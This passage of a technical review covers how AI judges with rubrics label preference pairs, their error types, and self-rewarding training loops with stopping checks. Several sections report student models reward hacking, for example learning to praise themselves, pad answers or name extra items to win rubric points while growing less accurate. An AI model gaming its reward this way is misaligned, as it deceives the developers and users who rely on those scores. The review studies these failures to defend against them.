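The researchers collected 53,447 wrong passes from the four runs. GPT-5.4 read the explanations given by the training judge and the panel, and described what had gone wrong in each case. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table apply these types to the tick rubric.

| Error | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
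| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0 | It mentions tweezers but no rash |
| The judge infers something the answer never states | 34.6 | It suggests photographing the bite every week, and the judge assumes the reader will look for a rash |
| The answer is on the right topic but misses the specific point | 29.4 | It explains how ticks spread disease, and the judge accepts this as the rash warning |

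In nearly a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the judge passed an answer that met only one. The judge's instructions already said to pass a criterion only if every part was met, so stating this rule in the prompt isn't enough. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions. A better judge seems to make fewer of the same mistakes, although a single model sorted all the cases, which may explain some of the similarity.

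One precaution is to put only one fact in each criterion. If the first tick criterion is split into two, each with a weight of 2.5, the judge has to check for the rash warning separately. A then scores 0.75 and loses to B, which scores 0.8. The margin is small because A still gets 2.5 of the original 5 points for an incomplete answer. A program can instead withhold all 5 points unless the judge passes both facts, which brings A back to 0.5. Requiring the judge to quote the sentence that meets the criterion should help prevent it from crediting content it has only inferred.

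### When the rubric is incomplete

To study rubric omission, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical student model before and after it was trained with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models preferred the trained student's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained student's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
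|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The student met more of the criteria that reward content (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that penalise it (49.6%, down from 51.6%). It also made more false claims, since each added claim was another chance to be wrong.

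The judges behind the 78.4% had no rubrics, but they did have instructions to count errors and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions count against the kind of answer the trained student gave, so the 78.4% isn't a neutral verdict. The overall rating also fell much less on HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41. Still, each of the three judge models preferred the untrained student on most of the 500 questions and rated the trained student's answers as less accurate.

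### What carries over to stored pairs

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on rubric scores, not on stored preference pairs. Most related studies did the same, so these results apply only partly to preference pairs.

The same judge errors and rubric omissions decide which answer in a pair is the chosen one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a test that involved no training. It edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each type of edit changed a weighted rubric score. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that drops the most important advice and names one more symptom would therefore outscore the original and become the chosen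 answer.

If a judge wrongly passes both answers on the same criterion, the errors cancel and don't affect the preference label. The label may be wrong when the judge gives undeserved credit mainly to the worse answer, for example because it is longer or sounds more expert.

Unlike a stored dataset, a student in reinforcement learning can also search for the judge's weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by giving judges known biases. In one run on instruction-following tasks, answers earned a bonus for praising themselves. Qwen3-4B could write such praise 95% of the time when asked, but it took 478 training steps to start exploiting the bonus. When the bonus was for particular words, it took 116 steps. Students found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to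 appear in good answers.

The untrained student would have written few self-praising answers, so pairs made from its answers would hardly teach the habit. For stored pairs, the judges' error rates on those answers are therefore a better guide than the 65% and 75% reached late in training. This protects the developer only partly, because sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one also favors answers with undeserved credit, and making new pairs from the trained student gives it another chance to adapt to the judges.

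### Length, structure and other surface features

Judges reward surface features even without a rubric. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three general models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

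The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Disagreement was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, which is worse than random guessing. An example of vagueness is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health", compared with an answer that explains how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes.

Models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred it too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. A strong preference isn't necessarily a bias, so a developer should check whether people share it before removing it. The general models disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

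Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding preference pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, because people liked structured answers and the new pairs taught the models to avoid them.

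Reward models can be biased toward longer answers or shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models wrong answers to school mathematics problems, along with correct answers in a short version (171 words on average) and a padded one (477 words). An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded, and could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five also favoured wrong answers stated directly over those stated with some doubt.

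A preference for short answers can make a student trained with DPO write much shorter ones, as a small study dated November 2026 shows. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's short Chinese essays sound less like AI. The prompts asked for about 300 characters. A judge with no rubric compared pairs of the model's essays in both orders, and Qian kept the pairs where the two verdicts agreed. The essays in a pair never differed by more than 100 characters, but the chosen one was shorter in 68% of pairs. After the model was trained on 240 pairs, its median essay length fell from 237 characters to 75.

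Even when the data was restricted to pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 30 characters, the essays still came out much shorter than before, perhaps because a conversational style tends to be brief. Adding a term that rewards the student for reproducing the chosen answer worked better. With a small weight on this term, the essays stayed longer and the judge preferred them to the untrained model's in 77% of 24 comparisons, counting ties as half. A larger weight kept the length but lost the conversational style. These results come from one tiny model, one judge and one kind of text, and Qian couldn't confirm that people share the judge's preferences. But the collapse resembles what happened when a student learned to prefer three headings to two.

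A developer can easily check for this before training by counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one. Limiting the length difference within each pair isn't enough, because DPO can learn from which answer is longer even when the difference is small.

### Dropping criteria at random

A student can exploit a weakness in a criterion more easily if that criterion counts towards the score at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

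The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the students' answers to new questions. The table gives Claude's scores for students with 8 billion parameters. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600, the last third of training.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
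|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but didn't stop it, and it barely changed the peak. A developer who stopped training at the peak without dropout would have done better than one who used dropout and kept going. Dropout is still useful to a developer who can't afford a strong judge to find the peak.

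It probably helps less with stored pairs, because it works by changing the criteria at every step, and a stored label stays the same. A developer could instead score each pair on many random subsets of the rubric and drop the pair if the result often changes. In the tick example, the lenient judge passes A on everything, so B can't win on any subset. But the two answers tie whenever the petroleum jelly criterion is missing, so the check would show that A's win depends on that criterion alone, though not that the label is wrong.

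### Grouping the criteria

In a weighted sum, easy criteria can also make up for a missed essential one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained on such sums answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

In the proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics, a model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medicine, these might be ruling out emergencies, examining the patient and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", and an answer that triggers it loses the credit for that group.

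The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several ways of turning the criteria into a reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, and appropriateness with separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. Both scores are out of 100.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
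| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Cutting the length of answers barely helped, so the long answers were probably a symptom of the weighted sum. Changing how the scores combine helped much more. In medicine, showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for one score did as well as the full method, so it is the simplest change to try when labelling medical pairs. It worked less well in science, where the full method recovered 7.5 points of lost appropriateness and the simpler versions recovered at most 3.2.

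None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the level of the untrained model. Training the same model to copy ready-made answers from the dataset that supplied the rubrics worked better, raising its appropriateness to 66.3, though the model lost about five points on each of two knowledge tests.

Grouping also requires the judge to pass a group only when every criterion in it is met, which Mahmoud and colleagues found judges do badly. The protocol-level method has the judge give one verdict per group. It would be safer to collect a verdict on each criterion and use a program to compute whether the group passes.

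### Testing a rubric against bad answers

Grouping can't add a check that is missing from the checklist. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing checks before anyone uses the rubric. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model confirms that the answer has a serious fault, and a third revises the rubric until the answer fails. The cycle runs up to seven times. In the paper's example, the original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

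Their main test is similar to labelling pairs. For each prompt in nine sets of labelled pairs, each method produced a rubric, and GPT-4.1-mini used it to score both answers. The better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time with the hardened rubrics, compared with 74.0% with the best rival method and 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote in one go.

Writing out the bad answers was important. When the attacking model only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%. The rubrics barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. The size of the gain also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. On one group of tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 62.1% to 73.6%, while GLM-5.1 went from 85.4% to 86.3%. The extra calls may not be worth the cost for a developer with a strong rubric writer. The main comparison includes only methods that use rubrics, so it doesn't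 show whether a judge without one would have labelled the pairs better.

### A final comparison without the rubric

A judge that hasn't seen the rubric might catch problems the rubric omits. After the first judge has used the rubric to pick a winner, a developer can show both answers to a second judge without the rubric, ask which is better overall, and keep the pair only if the verdicts agree. In the tick example, a competent second judge should notice the false claim about Lyme disease in answer C, and the developer would then discard the pair.

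Mahmoud and colleagues used judges without rubrics to diagnose reward hacking but didn't test them as a filter. The nearest evidence is from CAPS, which scores answers with and without the criterion and got better results by combining the two judges than by using either alone.

Judges without a rubric can disagree sharply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two of them to compare the untrained model with the model trained on weighted sums. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so DeepSeek as the final judge would have passed almost every pair, while GPT-5.6-luna would have passed few. Using two judges from different families is therefore safer than using one, and ideally neither should be related to the models that wrote the answers.

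These judges also reintroduce the preference for vague and flattering answers that a rubric may have been meant to control. Their instructions should name the unwanted features, as Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions named padding and factual errors.

The filter could discard a lot of data. In the Scale AI study, majority verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on only 27.8% of the medical questions and 58.5% of the HealthBench questions, excluding ties. Those comparisons were between a trained and an untrained student, so two samples from the same student should produce fewer conflicts. It is worth having a person read some of the discarded pairs, because a fault that recurs in answers that win under the rubric is a good candidate for a new criterion.

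## Repeating the cycle with the model's own labels

A student that has learned from one batch of preference pairs should write better answers than those in the batch. If it can also judge answers, it can make the next batch itself, train on it, and repeat. This self-rewarding training needs no teacher and no new human labels. But the same model writes and judges the answers, so training on wrong labels can also make the next round's judge worse.

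### How a round works

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model gives its reasons and then scores an answer out of 5. They kept a judging example only if the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Each round then had five steps.

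1. Collect new prompts.
2. Sample four answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the same model score every answer from 0 to 5, three times, and take the average.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the pair if the scores are equal.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO. The trained model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

The first of the paper's three iterations is fine-tuning on human data. The model learned from its own labels only in the other two, which used 3,964 and then 6,942 pairs.

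| Stage | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| After one self-labelled round | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| After two self-labelled rounds | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

The model seemed to get better at both writing answers and judging them. The evidence for better writing came mostly from a benchmark judged by GPT-4, and the answers more than doubled in length, so some of the gain may be padding. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. The gains in judging are small enough to be partly due to chance. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual ones.

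The cycle also relied partly on other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when each training run should stop. Without Claude 2's check, the procedure is riskier than the one Yuan and colleagues tested.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a fairer test of whether the gains come from length. The researchers repeated self-rewarding training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct but changed how the pairs were picked. The chosen answer was the shortest of those scoring close to the top, and the rejected answer was the longest of those scoring close to the bottom. For example, if scores run from 1 to 5 and "close" means within a tenth of that range, the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.6. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5% while the answers grew by only 3%. So the method can produce gains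 that length doesn't explain, at least when GPT-4 is the judge.

Yuan and colleagues found little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning compared with other tasks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge a solution step by step instead of all at once.

### When the two answers grow alike

As a model improves, its worst answers improve too. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds and used GPT-4o-mini to score both answers in each pair. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

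Similar answers weaken the training signal. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where *m* is the margin β[*d*(*y_w*) − *d*(*y_l*)]. The square bracket contains the change that would make the chosen answer more likely, minus the change that would make the rejected one more likely. If the model represents the two answers in nearly the same way, these changes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. The gradient therefore vanishes as the answers converge, provided that the constant, which depends on the pair, doesn't grow.

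In their experiment, progress slowed but didn't stop. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 11.0% in the first round, and then to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. One reason may be that common training algorithms, such as Adam, rescale small gradients, so the updates can stay about the same size while noise makes up more of each one. Training on pairs of similar answers also risks lowering the probability of the chosen answer, as Razin and colleagues described.

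The proposed remedy takes the two answers in each pair from different stages of training. In each round, the current model and the initial model both answer every prompt, and the current model scores all the answers. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If the future model writes an answer that scores higher than the chosen one, that answer replaces it. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

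Two rounds of this take about as much computation as four ordinary rounds, because each round trains two models. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training. Using old rejected answers without the future model gave 29.1% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from the old answers. The gain over the ordinary method was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 18.1% to 35.9%, than for Llama-3.1-70B, which went from 32.9% to 33.7%.

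Pairing new answers with old ones also means that any trait that training has made more common, such as length, separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones in every round. Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from 1,324 to 2,063 characters in two rounds, more than in four rounds of the ordinary method. Self-preference can also affect the labels, because the current model now compares its own writing with another model's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help if self-rewarding training brings no improvement.

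### When label errors reach the judge

The other way the cycle can fail is more damaging, because the model gets worse rather than just no longer improving. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how many wrong labels it takes to cause this.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained to answer questions safely. In each round, the model wrote five answers per question and labeled each one safe or unsafe, and these labels determined the preference pairs. GPT-5 served as the oracle, an outside judge whose labels count as correct. Quality is the share of the model's answers that GPT-5 accepts. Agreement is the share of answers on which the model's label matches GPT-5's.

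Before training, quality was 89.9% and agreement was 84.8%. After three ordinary rounds, quality was 92.2% and agreement was 91.1%. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the experiment after flipping some of the correct verdicts in the first round. Flipping 5% lowered the initial agreement to 80.6%, but quality still rose by 0.3 points over three rounds. With 10% flipped, agreement started at 76.3% and quality fell by 6.1 points. With 15% flipped, agreement started at 72.1% and quality fell by 13.3 points. In the most extreme run, agreement started at 17.0% and only 11.6% of the final answers were acceptable.

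Wrong labels can harm any model trained on them, so this doesn't yet show that the cycle itself caused the harm. To test that, Zhu and colleagues ran a control with a frozen judge. Both versions went through the same first round, with the same flipped labels, and then two rounds without flipping. In those two rounds, one version used the newly trained model as its judge, as self-rewarding training normally does, and the other used the original model. The table shows the changes in quality in percentage points, with the first-round figures calculated from the reported totals.

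| Initial agreement (%) | Round 1 (same for both) | Rounds 2 and 3, self-updating judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6 | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3 | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1 | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0 | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the bad labels did almost no direct harm to the answers. Nearly all the damage came later, from a judge trained on those labels. The run that started at 76.3% is especially misleading because its first round improved the answers by about a point, so a developer who tested the model only after that round would have seen no reason to stop.

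Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shared weights. If wrong labels change the weights in a way that makes the model a worse judge, its next labels contain more errors, which make it worse still. They prove this for a single small update but not for a series of rounds. The exact size of each drop is also uncertain. When initial agreement was 67.8%, the self-updating version lost 9.2 points in the last two rounds, less than it lost when initial agreement was 72.1%. The contrast with the frozen judge is much more consistent than the individual figures.

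### Why the threshold doesn't transfer

The threshold of about 80% agreement comes from Llama-3.1-8B on these safety questions, so it can't be treated as a general safe level for self-rewarding training. Qwen3-4B started at 78.5% agreement on a set of science questions, within the range where Llama-3.1-8B went from improving to declining, and still improved slightly over three rounds. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% on the safety questions, and its quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% even though no labels were flipped.

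Raw agreement is also a flawed measure because it depends on the share of good answers. About 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were acceptable at the start, so a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time. That is higher than the model's actual 84.8%, but such a judge couldn't produce any useful pairs. On the science questions, Qwen3-4B got only about a third of its answers right, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 32%. Agreement figures for two tasks are therefore comparable only if the share of good answers is similar. A more useful measure for preference pairs is how often the judge picks the right answer when exactly one of the two is good.

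### What the theory proves

A theory paper from February 2026 gives a more hopeful account. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can stabilise a model even if it starts out poorly. But in their analysis the model never writes a judgement. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

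With this reward, the ideal model after a round of DPO gives each answer its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose β is 1 and a model names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president with probability 0.5, Cyril Ramaphosa with 0.3 and someone else with 0.2. Squaring and rescaling raises Zuma to 0.66 and lowers Ramaphosa to 0.24. The round makes the model's most likely answer more likely, whether or not that answer is right.

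The theorems concern this sureness. Fu and colleagues say that a model fails on a prompt if it gives too little probability to its own most likely answer. They measure the initial model by κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of that answer. If the most likely answer always has a probability of 0.01, κ₀ is 100. One theorem shows that in some hard cases, a single round with *n* samples must fail on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ₀/*n*). The main theorem limits the share of failures after *T* rounds:

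$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

*F_T* is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, so a smaller δ sets a stricter threshold. The sign ≲ means "at most", ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The initial model's influence is in the last term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds because *q* is less than 1.

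The proof assumes that training can reach the ideal model in each round. It also assumes that, on every prompt in every round, the most likely answer has a probability of at least *c* and is more likely than any other answer by a fixed margin, γ. These are strong conditions for a language model, since even the most likely long answer has a tiny probability. Fu and colleagues work out the result for linear softmax models, a simple class of models, and leave transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work.

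The definition of *c* also weakens the main claim. Because *c* is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/*c*. The shrinking term is never larger than the fixed term next to it, so repeating the cycle can at most halve the bound, which means little in a result that ignores constant factors. The theorem doesn't establish that repetition helps more than this, though it may help far more in practice.

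The theorem and the label-flipping experiment measure different things, so they don't conflict. A model that settles firmly on Zuma succeeds by the theorem's standard but fails by an outside judge's. The theorem also leaves out the mechanism that Zhu and colleagues blame, which is that the model gets worse at writing verdicts, because the model in the theorem never writes any. Fu and colleagues go beyond their proof when they describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, since the proof covers confidence and consistency, and a biased model can have both.

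### Should the judge learn, stay fixed or get outside help?

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* raises the opposite concern to that of Zhu and colleagues. It argues that if the writer improves and the judge doesn't, training either runs out of useful signal or leads to reward hacking, where the writer learns to get higher scores from the judge without writing better answers. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking occurs in self-rewarding training, though the growth in answer length is the most visible hint that it can.

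The proposed solution also trains the judge. The model judges each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose scores vary most and have the model, acting as a "meta-judge", choose the more accurate of two judgements of that answer. It compares the judgements in both orders. The best and worst judgements become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the ordinary ones.

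After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 39.4% with the meta-judge and 35.5% for self-rewarding training without it. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, but the version with the meta-judge was ahead in every round. The judge improved less reliably than the answers. The researchers trained it only in the first two rounds, and its agreement with human rankings peaked after the second and then declined. The meta-judge also adds no new information. If the model has wrongly learned that Zuma is the president, it will probably favour the judgement that repeats the error.

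CREAM, a method from 2025, instead reduces the influence of doubtful labels. It measures how closely the rankings of the same answers agree between rounds, then trains on each pair partly as labelled and partly reversed. The less the rankings agree, the more weight the reversed version gets, which works much like a soft label. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B started with a quality of 88.6% and fell to 56.4% after three ordinary rounds with CREAM, compared with 45.4% without it. Successive versions of a model share most of their errors, so they can agree on a wrong label.

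Freezing the judge prevents the kind of decline seen in the label-flipping experiment, with little loss in performance. In ordinary training on the safety questions, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with a self-updating one. The frozen judge's agreement with GPT-5 stayed at 84.8%, while the self-updating judge's rose to 91.1%, so freezing also keeps the judge from improving when the labels are good. Three rounds are too few to show whether a student model would eventually learn to exploit a frozen judge, as student models did with GPT-4o-mini over hundreds of training steps in Mahmoud and colleagues' work.

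Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the judge still changes, but more slowly. At the start of each round, they find the directions of weight change that would most affect the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. During training, they halve the part of each update that lies in those directions. Llama-3.2-3B then ended its ordinary training at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, though still below where it began. The three models that were already stable lost at most 0.3 points. The method slows helpful changes in the judge as well as harmful ones, because it has no way to separate them.

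Only outside labels can correct an error that the model makes consistently. When Zhu and colleagues corrected some of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong verdicts in the first round instead of adding errors, quality reached 95.6% after three rounds, the best result in the experiment. A separate judge can also help. Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of Auto-J, a model trained to judge. Auto-J's 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the model judging itself, and its 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better.

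On this evidence, a developer should use outside labels in the first round, before the judge has been trained on its own mistakes. After that, the developer should keep the old judge by default and replace it only when a new one better matches outside labels on the current model's answers. Training the judge on its own judgements is also worth trying, if the retrained judge has to pass the same test. Nobody has yet compared all these remedies on the same model and task.

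### When to stop

The model's own scores can't show when to stop, because they will rise steadily even if the model has learned to reward the wrong qualities. Each round therefore needs a few measurements from outside the cycle.

| Check after each round | Reason to stop |
|---|---|
| Compare the model's verdicts on its new answers with outside verdicts | Agreement is lower than in the round before |
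| Have an outside judge compare the new model with the previous one, on prompts kept out of training | The new model no longer wins |
| Have an outside model score both answers in a sample of pairs | The gap is no larger than the difference between two scores of the same answer |
| Measure answer length and repetition | Answers keep growing without a gain in length-controlled comparisons, or start to loop |

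The first check needs fairly few labels. Zhu and colleagues estimated agreement from small random samples and found that the estimates typically varied by 3 points with 32 labels and by about 1 point with 256. Allowing for more variation is safer, because when agreement is near 80%, the margin of error is about 5 points for a simple random sample of 256 answers and about 14 for a sample of 32. The smaller sample couldn't distinguish the run that gained 0.3 points from the one that lost 13.3.

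Agreement can also stay high while the answers get worse, so the outside comparison of answers is needed as well. In a run with training prompts designed to mislead the judge, Qwen3-4B's quality on general knowledge questions fell from 62.4% to 60.3%, even though its verdicts still agreed with the oracle's 85.6% of the time.

If the gap between chosen and rejected answers closes while quality holds steady, the answers in each pair have probably become too similar to be useful for training, and older rejected answers or harder prompts may restart progress. If agreement falls, more rounds will probably make things worse. The developer should then return to the last model that passed the checks, discard the labels made since, and get outside labels before trying again. If the model produces looping text, as in the Llama 3-8B replication, the developer should do the same and also search the training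 data for the repetition. These steps require keeping every round's model and labels, since the damage may appear a round or two after the labels that caused it.

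## Comparing AI labels with human labels

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 as an outside judge of a self-labelling model. An AI judge like this usually stands in for people, which raises three separate questions. Do its labels match the ones people would give? Do people like a model trained on its labels as much as one trained on human labels? Are human labels the right standard?

Comparing AI labels with human labels directly can give a different result from comparing the models trained on them. In one experiment on harmful requests, an AI judge's labels matched human labels on only about 72% of pairs, but people rated the model trained on the judge's labels as harmless more often than the model trained on human labels.

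### How to read an agreement rate

Suppose one answer in every pair really is better, and two people each recognise it 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on only 68% of pairs. More generally, if a person is right with probability *a* and a judge with probability *b*,

$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

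The table applies this to a person who is right 80% of the time.

| Judge's accuracy (%) | Agreement with the person (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 (coin toss) | 50 |
| 70 | 62 |
| 80 | 68 |
| 90 | 74 |
| 100 | 80 |

If a human labeler is wrong on a fifth of the pairs, a perfect judge will agree with that labeler on only 80% of them, and a coin toss will agree on 50%. Going from a coin toss to a perfect judge therefore raises agreement by 30 points and accuracy by 50, so a 6-point gap in agreement between two judges means a 10-point gap in accuracy.

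To interpret an agreement rate, a developer therefore needs to know how often two people agree on the same pairs. If two equally accurate people agree on 68% of pairs, the formula puts each at 80% accuracy. A judge that matches one of them on 74% of pairs would then be 90% accurate, better than either person.

This reasoning fails if the judge and the people make the same mistakes. For example, a judge and a person might both always choose the worse answer when it is longer, which happens in 20% of pairs, and each be right on 90% of the other pairs, with independent mistakes. They would agree on about 86% of all pairs, although each would be right on only 72%. Two labellers with that accuracy and fully independent mistakes would agree on about 60%.

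The agreement rate also depends on how the study is set up. The majority vote of three people who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time, so a good judge agrees with it more often than with one person. Letting people declare a tie lowers agreement because there are more ways to differ, while leaving out pairs that people found difficult raises it.

### Measured agreement rates

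Published rates vary widely, and these choices explain much of the variation. A small comparison by Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, shows how easily such figures mislead. The table shows it alongside the results Lee and colleagues got with their best prompt for each task, and the check on Claude Opus 4.8 by Bell and colleagues.

| Study | Labels compared with the judge's | Judge matches them (%) | People match each other (%) |
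|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | One person's, clear-cut pairs only | 78.0 | 73 to 77, not limited to clear-cut pairs |
| Lee and colleagues, helpfulness | One person's | 69.1 | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues, harmlessness | One person's | 72.1 | Not given |
| Yan and colleagues | Trained experts' | 64 | 70, on other items |
| Yan and colleagues | Hired outsiders' | 44 | 70, on other items |
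| Bell and colleagues, easy comparison | Majority of several people | 96.6 | Not given |
| Bell and colleagues, close comparison | Majority of several people | 60.7 | 66 |

Lee and colleagues take the first row as a sign that PaLM 2 labels summaries well, since it agreed with people slightly more often than people agree with one another. But they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human labeller strongly preferred one summary, while the 73–77% comes from an earlier estimate for the dataset. People would probably agree more often on the clear-cut pairs too, so the comparison makes the model look better than it should.

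Yan and colleagues had two groups label the same 209 items: trained annotators inside their company, whom they call experts, and outsiders hired from the public. The annotators could pick either answer or call the two equal. The groups gave the same label 70% of the time and picked opposite answers only 4.5% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one group picked an answer and the other called the two equal.

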